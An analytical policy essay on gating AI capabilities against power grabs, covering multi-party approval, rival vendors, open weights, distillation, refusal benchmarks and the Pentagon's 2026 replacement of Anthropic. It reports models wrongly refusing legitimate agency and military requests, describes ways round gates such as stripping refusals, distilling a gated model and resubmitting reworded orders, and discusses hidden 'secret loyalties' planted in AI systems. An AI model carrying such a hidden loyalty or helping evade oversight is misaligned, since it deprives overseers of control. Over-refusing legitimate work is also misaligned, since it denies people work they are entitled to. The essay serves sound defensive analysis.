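# Can access to a dangerous AI capability be controlled by restricting one model? Rival vendors, open models and distillation

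## What does a gate on one AI model control, and what does it leave open?

A gate on an AI system is any check that a request must pass before the system carries it out. It can be a limit in a contract, a refusal trained into the model, or a required sign-off. Multi-party authorization, often written k-of-n, requires k out of n named people or systems to approve a command before it runs. Armed forces have long used a two-person version to guard nuclear weapons. Some proposals would apply the rule to government AI for high-consequence commands, meaning those whose misuse could help a small group seize or entrench power, such as orders to use force, spy on citizens or attack networks.

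Group size matters because abuses of power have usually needed many people. Clerks pull files, analysts sort them and officers knock on doors, and any of them may refuse or tell others. An AI system that does the clerks' and analysts' work removes some of these people, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* treats a seizure of power by a few people with advanced AI as possible even in established democracies. A sign-off rule brings some people back into the process. A faction here means a small group inside or near government that wants unauthorized AI help, and how much the rule achieves depends on where else the faction can get that help.

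### How a government comes by its AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and large enough computers can run the model. Vendors such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable available at a given time) private and sell access to the models. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models.

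A deployment is one installation of a model, with its own users, software, rules and logs. A vendor's products can behave differently between deployments. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Defence and intelligence users had a separate version, Claude Gov, and by January 2026 the usage terms for the Pentagon's suppliers were looser than the commercial ones. These details come from the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to cut the company off.

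Most people use a model over a network, sending prompts to computers run by the vendor or a cloud company, and the vendor can monitor that use and intervene. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect, in real time, activity Anthropic considers harmful, and that sometimes intervene. But for classified work, Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and the court found that Anthropic then can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The deployed copy stays the same until Anthropic trains a new model and the Pentagon installs it as a replacement.

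A government rarely has just one of these deployments. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), and all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the Pentagon's own account, presents the arrangement as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". The Pentagon has a separate set of suppliers for its classified networks, and on 1 May 2026 it signed agreements with seven companies to put their models there, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026).

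Militaries also acquire AI as part of other products. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes AI as an enabling technology: one weapon system may contain several AI components, and they may come with a new platform, an upgrade or shared software. The Pentagon's AI inventories are secret, so nobody outside it has a full list, and its unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 AI projects by 2023, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. A gate on all of the government's AI would first require finding all of it.

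### Where a gate can sit

The easiest place to put a gate is the vendor's contract, through a usage policy in which the customer promises not to use the model for certain things. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. Such a promise works when the customer intends to keep it or expects violations to be discovered.

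Contracts also bind the vendor. In October 2026 MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* described new Pentagon template clauses on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Under these clauses, a vendor has 15 business days to answer a written notice about outputs that seem to break those principles. Contracting officers may also ask about content moderation and safeguards. A customer who dislikes a model's refusals might well use such a clause to press the vendor to remove them.

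A vendor can train a model to refuse certain requests. These refusals are part of the weights, so they go wherever the weights go, including onto a classified network that the vendor can't see into, which is a major advantage over a contract. But the model can judge a request only from the text it is given, so it may turn away a legitimate researcher, as happened at the CDC, or accept a false account of who is asking and why. Refusals can also create political problems for the vendor. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's orders excluding Anthropic. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation under its terms of use. The district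 court had reached the opposite result under a different statute. If the appeals ruling stands, a government may lawfully treat trained refusals or terms of use as a defect in the product.

The software around the model enforces a sign-off rule by holding a request, notifying the approvers, and passing the request on only when enough of them agree. Automatic monitors can run in the same software, but monitoring alone does not block requests. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score but could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

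The choice of approvers is contentious. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a declaration in the lawsuit that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that his department would have to call the company in real time for any exception to its limits. He called this a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain" and a serious operational risk. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its usage policy. Whatever Anthropic said, Michael's reaction suggests that a defence ministry will resist approvers it doesn't employ, but a faction inside the ministry could more easily replace approvers who work there.

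### A target list that needs three approvals

Suppose a security agency requires three of five named officials to approve any high-consequence order before its model receives it. An aide to a senior official types in an order to compile a list of opposition organizers, journalists and lawyers, ranked for arrest, with their addresses, regular movements and associates. The software classes the order as high-consequence, holds it and notifies the five officials, who might be the agency's general counsel, its inspector general, a career intelligence officer, a civil liberties officer and the deputy director. Two approve and three refuse, so the model never receives the order.

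How much protection comes from requiring three of five officials to approve an order depends heavily on who the officials are. If each would approve with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do is a little under 1%. At 30% each, it is about 16%. If a faction already holds two of the seats, it needs only one more approval from the other three officials, and at 10% each its chance of getting one is about 27%. With three seats, it needs no other approvals. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, since the same superior may appoint all five officials and can dismiss those who refuse.

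Approval can also fail when the approvers are honest. Toh and Ayoub point out that commanders are generally supposed to verify targets that an AI system suggests, but may in practice defer to it too readily. Five officials who receive forty notices a day may likewise approve them too readily. The rule also covers only requests that the software recognizes as high-consequence, and compiling a list of people looks much like ordinary analytical work.

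Recording an order may be as useful as refusing it. A well-designed system logs the text of the order, the account that sent it, the time, and how each official voted. An inspector, a judge or a legislative committee could later use that log, and officials who know their names will appear in it have a reason to hesitate. These benefits depend on the log reaching someone the faction doesn't control. Claude Gov's risk scores, for example, did not reach Anthropic.

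The log records the order that failed at 10:40 but not what the aide did on a different system at 11:00.

### Three ways round the gate

The aide can try another vendor, which avoids the first vendor's contract, the first model's refusals and any sign-off rule that applies only to that deployment. The new vendor's terms and its model's refusals still apply, as does any sign-off rule the agency built into a platform that all the models share. Switching requires almost nothing new where several models are already available, and the Pentagon deliberately maintains that choice. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters it was a mistake to rely on only one model.

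Fewer of these controls apply to an open-weight model. Its licence may forbid the use, but no vendor monitors the user or can cut them off. Trained refusals come with the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with further training. A sign-off rule applies only if the people running the copy install one. The faction still has to find its own computers and the staff to run them.

Distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), gives the faction a model of its own that may come close to the restricted one. The student runs outside the teacher's deployment, so the sign-off rule doesn't apply to it and the vendor can't see how it is used, though the copying may well breach the vendor's contract. The student may also learn some of the teacher's refusals. The faction needs everything that an open-weight model requires, plus a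 large supply of the teacher's answers and the computing power and time for training. It has to collect those answers through the gate it wants to avoid, so they will come mostly from requests that the gate allows.

### What the faction still needs

A substitute is another system that does the task well enough for the person who was refused. To make the target list, the faction needs a substitute and four other things, and the value of the original gate depends on how scarce those four things are.

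- Computers come with the service when the substitute is another vendor. To run an open-weight model the faction needs servers of its own, and to train a student it needs more. Toh and Ayoub write that large-scale AI adoption takes vast amounts of data and massive computing power, but they have a whole military in mind. One list of a few thousand names is a far smaller job.
- Data is probably the harder part. No model knows from its training where a particular lawyer sleeps. That information sits in government databases and with commercial brokers, and Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data and the Coast Guard a tool for analysing social media. Some of what the faction wants is therefore for sale. The rest lies behind access rules that have nothing to do with AI.
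- Skilled staff have to install the system, connect it to the data and check what comes out. Goussac and Boulanin count a shortage of skilled workers among the obstacles that militaries meet when they acquire AI. A faction draws on a smaller pool, since its technicians must be both competent and loyal.
- Secrecy gets harder with each of the other three. Every technician is a possible witness, and servers and data leave invoices. The failed request has also put five officials on notice, at least three of whom objected.

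One of Vincent's anonymous sources is a harmless example of this. The official pays for Claude privately and says that 20 minutes of work at home can equal four hours on government systems, where the tools can't build agents or reach an inbox. So even staff of a department that has banned the vendor can get a capable substitute by buying a subscription. But the government's files stay at the office unless somebody carries them out, and the home version is the one with real-time safeguards and the stricter usage policy.

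The target list could be checked at several points, and the proposals differ over which to choose. Authorization could apply to the deployment, as in the three-of-five example, and bind whoever uses that installation. It could apply to the model, so that the same limits hold wherever its weights run. It could apply to a capability class, meaning every system able to compile such a list, whoever built it and wherever it runs. That would require someone to define the class and to have power over all the suppliers. Or it could apply to the action, through an action-side gate on the location database or the arrest order, which would work the same way no matter which model or clerk drew up the names.

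## Why can one willing supplier undo the refusals of all the others?

Coups have traditionally needed many soldiers to leave their barracks, occupy the right buildings and keep other units away. Forethought says this is why mature democracies rarely see coup attempts, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The aide with the target list needs only one vendor's model to agree. If the first refuses, the aide can give the same order to a second, whose answer doesn't depend on the first.

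If a plot needs 60 of 100 officers, and each independently has a 50% chance of joining, the plot has about a 3% chance of getting enough of them. A faction that needs only one of five AI suppliers has a 41% chance of finding one, even if each supplier independently refuses 90% of the time.

The faction fails only if every supplier refuses. If r1, r2 and so on up to rn are the suppliers' chances of refusing, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is the product of these numbers. So:

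chance that at least one accepts = 1 − (r1 × r2 × … × rn)

If five suppliers each independently refuse a faction's request 90% of the time, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten suppliers it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. To reduce the faction's chance with five suppliers to 10%, each would have to refuse about 98% of the time. If one supplier accepts everything, the chance that all five refuse is zero, however strict the other four are.

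The faction's chance depends heavily on how independently the suppliers decide. If all five always decided alike, asking all of them would be the same as asking one, and the chance would stay at 10%. Real suppliers fall somewhere between full independence and complete agreement.

The comparison slightly overstates how independently soldiers decide. Forethought notes that coups often succeed because they seem bound to succeed, which discourages opposition, and that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could stop other forces from intervening. Even so, a few battalions are hundreds of people or more, while the aide needs only one working account.

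### The unilateralist's curse

The supplier problem is an example of a more general one. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member could take a step that would significantly affect the rest. It shows that if each acts on their own judgment, the group takes the step more often than it should, even when all of them want only the common good.

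The most optimistic supplier decides for everyone. Suppose a project would do one unit of harm, and five well-meaning people each estimate its value with normally distributed random errors that have a standard deviation of one unit. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project beneficial, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 58%, and one is enough for the project to go ahead. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

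Standard examples are leaking information about weapons technology and a single country's use of geoengineering. The entry on the EA Forum (2022), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, adds the introduction of rabbits to Australia. The entry lists three remedies: deciding as a group, talking to the others before acting, or deferring to them. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone.

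AI vendors are in a worse position than the five well-meaning people. As in the original problem, the model that most underestimates the harm of a request is the one that fulfils it. But the faction also chooses which vendor to ask first and what to tell it, and vendors are paid for accepting.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a forum where the idea of the curse is popular, defends unilateral action and notes that the 2016 paper concedes that the historical record doesn't support the principle of conformity. This objection has some force for AI. A researcher at a public health agency whose legitimate question one model refuses is better off if a second model will answer it. If three vendors each wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate requests, independently, all three will refuse the same one about once in 8,000 requests. Being able to try other suppliers helps a faction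 find a willing one, but it also protects honest users from one supplier's mistakes, so making vendors conform would take away some of that protection.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw inherent to agents. Someone who knows that they might be wrong, and that several others have passed up the same opportunity, has a reason to hold back. A vendor could reason the same way, but only if it knew that four others had refused. Normally it sees only the request it receives. Schemes for sharing denial notices (reports that a supplier has turned down a request) are meant to provide the missing information.

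### When a refusal sets off an alarm

So far, a refusal has only meant that the faction has to ask again. Suppose instead that a supplier that refuses may also report the request to someone who can stop the faction.

Three things can then happen at each supplier. It accepts, with chance a. It refuses and raises an alarm, with chance (1 − a) × d, where d is the chance that a refusing supplier reports. Or it refuses silently, with chance (1 − a) × (1 − d), and only then does the faction go on to the next one. To succeed at the third supplier, for example, the faction needs two silent refusals and then an acceptance. Adding up the cases for n suppliers gives:

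chance of success before any alarm = a × the sum, for k from 0 to n − 1, of ((1 − a)(1 − d))^k

With five suppliers that each accept 10% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Chance that a refusing supplier reports | Faction succeeds before any alarm, 5 suppliers | The same, with an unlimited number of suppliers | Alarm before success, 5 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
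| 20% | 29% | 36% | 52% |
| 50% | 18% | 18% | 80% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

If suppliers that refuse a request never report it, a patient faction eventually succeeds if there are enough suppliers. If they report half the time, the faction's chance of success levels off at about 18%, and the fifth supplier adds almost nothing. Refusing is therefore still useful when another supplier might agree, provided the refusal is reported.

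A refusal also helps if it causes delay. A faction that needs its list before an election, and can arrange access to only two of the five suppliers by then, has a 19% chance of success instead of 41%, even if nobody reports anything.

Forethought recommends "AI whistleblowing", in which developers configure AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. It also recommends that developers log use and review it afterwards, because some misuse looks like legal activity, such as lobbying, and becomes visible only over many sessions. An alert, like the log of a failed order, is useful only if it reaches someone outside the plotters' control who acts on it.

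A vendor that reports refusals also has to be right most of the time. If it handled 10,000 sensitive but legitimate government requests a month, wrongly refused 5% of them and reported half of those refusals, the recipient would get 250 false alarms and could easily miss a real one.

The bigger weakness is that the formula treats all suppliers as equally strict. A faction that knows which supplier is most willing will go there first. If that supplier accepts 80% of the time, reporting by the others hardly matters, because the faction may never contact them. If the willing supplier is an open-weight model on the faction's own computers, there is nobody to report even a refusal. Reporting therefore works best against a faction that has to search for a willing supplier, but a faction can do much of that searching beforehand with harmless questions.

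### Why buy from several suppliers at all?

Forethought recommends that governments use several vendors for military AI, even though each extra supplier may give a faction another chance to find a willing one. Its recommendation comes from the same fear that might lead a government to prefer one vendor with one strict gate, which is that a small group could seize power. Forethought's concern is that governments can't simply trust the vendor. The Pentagon has its own, more practical reasons for using several vendors.

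Forethought's main worry is what it calls a secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the institution that bought it while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to insert one, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might also try. Today this would take a lot of technical work and would be hard to do unnoticed in a prominent system. But researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a trigger appears, and if AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, an executive could have them insert the loyalty without any human colleague knowing. Each generation could then pass it on to the next, so the loyalty could be in place long before any army tested the system.

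A single dominant vendor makes this worse. It would know far more than anyone else about hiding and detecting loyalties, so outsiders couldn't check its models. Its own audits would be unreliable because the AI systems carrying them out might share the loyalty, and no equally capable rival system would exist to monitor its models. Without competitors, the vendor would have less reason to share its best capabilities, so a few people might have them to themselves. A single loyalty or security flaw would also affect every system the government had.

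Forethought proposes a "balance of production", in which the government buys autonomous military systems from several providers so that no provider could carry out a coup by subverting its own. It adds that the underlying AI must also come from several developers, because if all the providers used one developer's AI to design or pilot their systems, that developer could still subvert all of them.

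Whether this conflicts with gating depends on how many systems the faction needs. Producing a target list takes only one, so having three vendors on the agency's network helps the aide by giving them three chances. But if an army buys its drones from three vendors, a loyalty hidden in one vendor's drones gives its owner about a third of the force and leaves the other two thirds available to resist. Forethought's remark about a few battalions suggests that a third might sometimes be enough, but its owner would still face an armed opponent, unlike a buyer of target lists.

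As well as diversity among vendors, Forethought suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should follow orders only if several people have approved them, with more approvers for larger changes of objective and perhaps a court able to veto unlawful orders. The two recommendations fit together if the vendors' systems, like the human approvers, have to agree before anything happens.

### Requiring two vendors out of three

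Suppose an agency sends each high-consequence order to systems from three vendors. Each system wrongly approves 10% of abusive orders and wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate ones, and the systems' errors are independent. The agency can act on one approval, or require two or three.

| Rule | Abusive orders that get through | Legitimate orders that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor's system decides alone | 10% | 5% |
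| 1 of 3 must approve | 27.1% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 must approve | 0.1% | 14.3% |

The first of the three-vendor rules, under which one approval is enough, describes a faction that can shop around. Requiring all three approvals nearly eliminates wrongful approvals, but it blocks one legitimate order in seven, which an armed force would hardly tolerate. Requiring two of three allows fewer wrongful orders and blocks fewer legitimate ones than relying on a single vendor, which is an argument for having several suppliers.

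Two conditions have to hold. The agency has to route orders through all three systems, since an official who can log in to any one of them directly brings the rate back to 27.1%. A refusal also has to be final. If the faction can reword an order and resubmit it, and each attempt has an independent 2.8% chance of success, it will probably have succeeded after 25 attempts.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. The three systems read the same order, so a convincing lie in it can mislead all three, and their vendors train on much of the same public text. If the systems decide as one in half of all cases and independently in the other half, the two-of-three rule lets through 6.4% of abusive orders, more than twice as many as when they always decide independently. The three-of-three rule lets through about 5%, or fifty times as many. But the chance of success for a faction that needs only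 one approval drops from 27% to about 19%. Similarity between vendors therefore weakens a government's cross-checks but makes it harder for a faction to shop around for approval.

### How alike are different vendors' refusals?

Vendors differ widely in how often their models refuse. On identical biology research prompts, *RefusalBench* (2026) recorded refusal rates from 0.6%, for models including Amazon's Nova Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others, along with control requests that wouldn't shift anyone's power. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%.

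All 24 models nevertheless refused most often when the user would gain power by taking it from someone else (23.6% on average), less often when the other party would merely lose power (14.5%), and least when nobody would lose any (3.1%). For power grabs, the average rose to 41.3% when a whole society would lose power. The models seem to order requests similarly but have very different thresholds for refusing them. This is close to the worst case for gating, because the most permissive model then accepts everything the others accept and more. These rates shouldn't be used to predict refusals of requests for help with a coup, because many of the requests were about everyday matters, such as a promotion at someone else's expense, and none specified harmful means.

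Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five vendors' models in March 2026 on scenarios inspired by historical authoritarian regimes, such as building a system of mass surveillance and repression. When Hall asked directly, Claude and GPT resisted every request, Gemini resisted most, Grok complied with half and DeepSeek complied with nearly 80%. Someone refused by Claude and GPT could therefore have got help with nearly 80% of the requests from DeepSeek alone, and possibly with more by also trying Grok. AI models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human ratings.

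The most willing vendor isn't always the same one. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a study by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, measured whether models would try to persuade people on topics such as terrorist recruitment. GPT and Claude models had almost stopped complying, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Gemini had been fairly strict in Hall's direct tests.

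A vendor's home country can also matter. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with requests about lawful political activity that were identical except for the place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the place was in China than when it was abroad or invented. A faction in one country might therefore find that a foreign model is less likely to refuse requests about that country's politics. In the paper's preliminary tests with reworded requests, the strictest models were not the hardest to get round, so a high refusal rate may overstate how well a vendor's models resist a persistent user.

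For a faction, how often a second model accepts requests that the first refused matters more than either model's overall compliance rate. *FalseReject (2025)* tested models on harmless prompts that look harmful. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 87.5% of them and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with 56.3%. However much their failures overlapped, DeepSeek-R1 must have complied fully with at least 71% of the prompts that Llama refused or answered only in part. The figure would probably be lower for harmful requests, since FAR.AI reports that frontier models refuse virtually all plain requests for help with a crime.

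Models from the same vendor can also refuse different requests. In *HealthBench-Psych (2026)*, a test of 610 conversations related to mental health, Claude Opus 5 refused ten and Claude Fable 5 refused three, with no conversation refused by both. With numbers this small, two models refusing at random would almost never overlap either, so the result rules out only a strong similarity. *Conduct Under Pressure (2026)*, which covered 60 models, found that whether a model warned the user or offered an alternative when pressed depended consistently on its vendor, so an agency that wants three separate opinions should probably buy models from different vendors.

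A two-of-three rule can fail when the systems differ in strictness. An unrelated project, *RefusalBench (2025)*, used models from four vendors to check its test questions and kept only those that all four approved. On one set of questions, their agreement averaged 0.19 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On another, Amazon's Nova Pro approved almost everything. If one of the three systems guarding a high-consequence order behaved like that, the faction would need only one more approval from the other two, and its chance of success would rise from 2.8% to 19%, which is worse than relying on a single strict vendor. Under a three-of-three rule, the permissive system would add no protection, but the other two would still both have to approve, and 1% of abusive orders would get through.

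Mistakes about legitimate orders seem to cluster too. *ARMOR 2025 (2026)* tested 20 models on military questions and found few refusals, at most 1.7% for any model it lists. But those refusals tended to fall on high-consequence matters, such as when troops may open fire and how to treat detainees. An average of 5% wrongful refusals could therefore hide a much higher rate on the orders this kind of rule is meant for. Models from different vendors also over-refuse in some of the same ways. In *Blind Refusal (2026)*, 18 model configurations from seven families refused 75.4% of requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, so a resister making such a request would gain little by switching models.

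The most dangerous errors for cross-checking are those in which models wrongly approve the same request, and Hall found an example. When he asked for routine changes to software whose authoritarian purpose was plain from the surrounding code, all five models complied almost every time. These included Claude and GPT, even though vendors had differed widely on direct requests. For these tasks, sending the order to three of the models would add very little protection, whichever rule the agency used.

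Models from different companies can also make the same factual mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right? (2026)* tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 hard science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. They sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. The larger *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)*, which covered collections of 349 and 71 models, found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed, despite having no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so two-of-three approval may protect less as the vendors' models improve.

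## How long did it take the Pentagon to replace a vendor that refused its terms?

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 offers a rare chance to measure how long a buyer takes to replace an AI vendor. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon went to other vendors, and officials, judges and reporters have dated most of the steps. Unlike a faction's plot, this was an open dispute between a government and a supplier. Both sides argued in public and in court, and the government announced its deadlines.

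### From four contracts to one refusal

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the maker of Grok. Of the four companies' models, only Anthropic's Claude was used in the Pentagon's classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The Pentagon used Claude there through Palantir, the contractor that runs the military's main platform for intelligence data.

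That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept only those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

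The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a meeting on 24 February at which Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors to choose from, none of which had raised them. He said that if Anthropic didn't accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February.

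At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so the Pentagon had to replace Claude while using it in a war.

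### Three clocks

The time it took to replace Claude depends on which of three steps counts as the replacement.

| Step | Evidence | Time after the order of 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a replacement | OpenAI's announcement; the agreements of 1 May | Hours for one vendor, nine weeks for eight |
| Clearing a replacement for classified networks | Statements by two Pentagon officials | Roughly 7 to 19 weeks |
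| Moving the work | Michael's estimate in September; the Pentagon's announcement in October | 28 weeks for about 90%, 31 weeks for the announced end |

The Pentagon signed quickly partly because much of the work was already done. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that the Pentagon already had contracts with three of Anthropic's rivals, and that Emil Michael, its technology chief, had been negotiating with other AI firms as well as Anthropic. A buyer with no existing relationship with a second vendor would have needed longer.

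On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, one more than Martin reported: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX was included as the supplier of Grok, and Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, lists it as xAI. The agreements cover the networks for secret data and for the most sensitive material. Michael said that the Pentagon had deliberately signed up both open-source and proprietary suppliers.

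A signed agreement didn't put a model on those networks, and DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies had authorization to run there. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, cloud companies and the department test its security and compare its answers to realistic prompts with those of earlier models and of people. Claude's replacements presumably faced something similar. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said on 17 March it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, which puts the start in mid-April at the earliest. On 10 September Michael said that the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved "months ago", so if he was right a substitute was running on classified networks by about mid-July.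 The range of 7 to 19 weeks is loose because it rests only on these two statements. The Pentagon's security agency had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, so either the department hurried or the new suppliers had completed much of the vetting earlier.

Moving work off Claude took longest, and the time depended on how deeply it was built into other systems. Civilian agencies that offered it as a separate tool dropped it almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked access on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. Contractors also moved quickly. In early March, Capital Brief quoted Harstrick, most of whose companies had large defence contracts, as saying that they were already replacing Claude.

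In Maven, analysts organized satellite images and drone footage, then passed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology for one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. These details come from MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools were "not just plug and play".

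The Pentagon overran its own deadlines. Hegseth's order of 27 February allowed six months, until 27 August, and a memorandum of 5 March gave all parts of the department 180 days, until 1 September. By September the deadline had moved to 30 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and a spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement.

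Claude kept running throughout. Anthropic couldn't switch off the copy on the classified networks, and Hegseth had ordered the company to keep supplying its services during the transition. The seven months are therefore how long an orderly handover took, and we can infer little from them about how long the Pentagon would have coped if the model had stopped working on the first day.

### Was Claude still in Maven in September?

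Michael's account is hard to reconcile with the BBC's. He told reporters that all the Maven work had moved months before, which would mean the hardest part of the job took less than five months. The BBC's sources, who included former defence officials and contractors, said the department was still using Claude in the last week of September for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They also said that Palantir's platform contained Claude and that staff had used it there "in particular" for intelligence work.

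But the BBC's report gives no date for the use inside Maven, so both accounts could be true if the late use was in other systems, within the 10% that Michael said was left. It would be odd to leave intelligence work for a war until last, though perhaps it was hard to move. Michael may also have counted Maven as finished once its users could choose another model, even if some still chose Claude.

Everyone who spoke on the record had a stake in the matter. Michael was defending his own policy. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said on CBS in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir is a supplier, and its product had to keep working through the change. The BBC's anonymous sources had less to gain, but some may have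 disliked the policy.

Even the October date may not mark a complete end to the Pentagon's use of Claude. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", which doesn't rule out other uses.

One of them may be cybersecurity. In April Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, a model with an advanced ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The district court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the defence department, began deploying Mythos that month, after Hegseth had declared its maker a supply chain risk. Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". The government apparently didn't think a rival's model would do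 equally well for this task, so it kept dealing with the vendor it was trying to remove. (An export restriction that the Commerce Department put on two later Claude models in June, and lifted after 18 days, was a separate action.)

### What the Pentagon got in exchange

Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok much faster than both. Vincent gives no test results to support this. A former senior defence official told the BBC that there had been concern about the move from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools. The official who worked faster with Claude at home was complaining mainly about features missing from the government portal, so the complaint is weak evidence about the models. This evidence suggests that the substitutes were good enough for the Pentagon to carry on,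 but not whether they were better or worse than Claude.

The limits in the new contracts are no clearer. The Pentagon said the May agreements cover "lawful operational use", which repeats the condition Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's February deal reportedly included a "safety layer", meaning technical protections that might block some requests. Amodei called it "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked in March. He had just lost the business to OpenAI, but that alone is no reason to dismiss his description, since whether such a layer limits anything depends on who can change it.

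Kahn welcomed the agreements partly because users could compare models and "shop around". That is sensible for ordinary work, but it also lets an official whose request one model has refused try another, as the aide with the target list could at 11:00.

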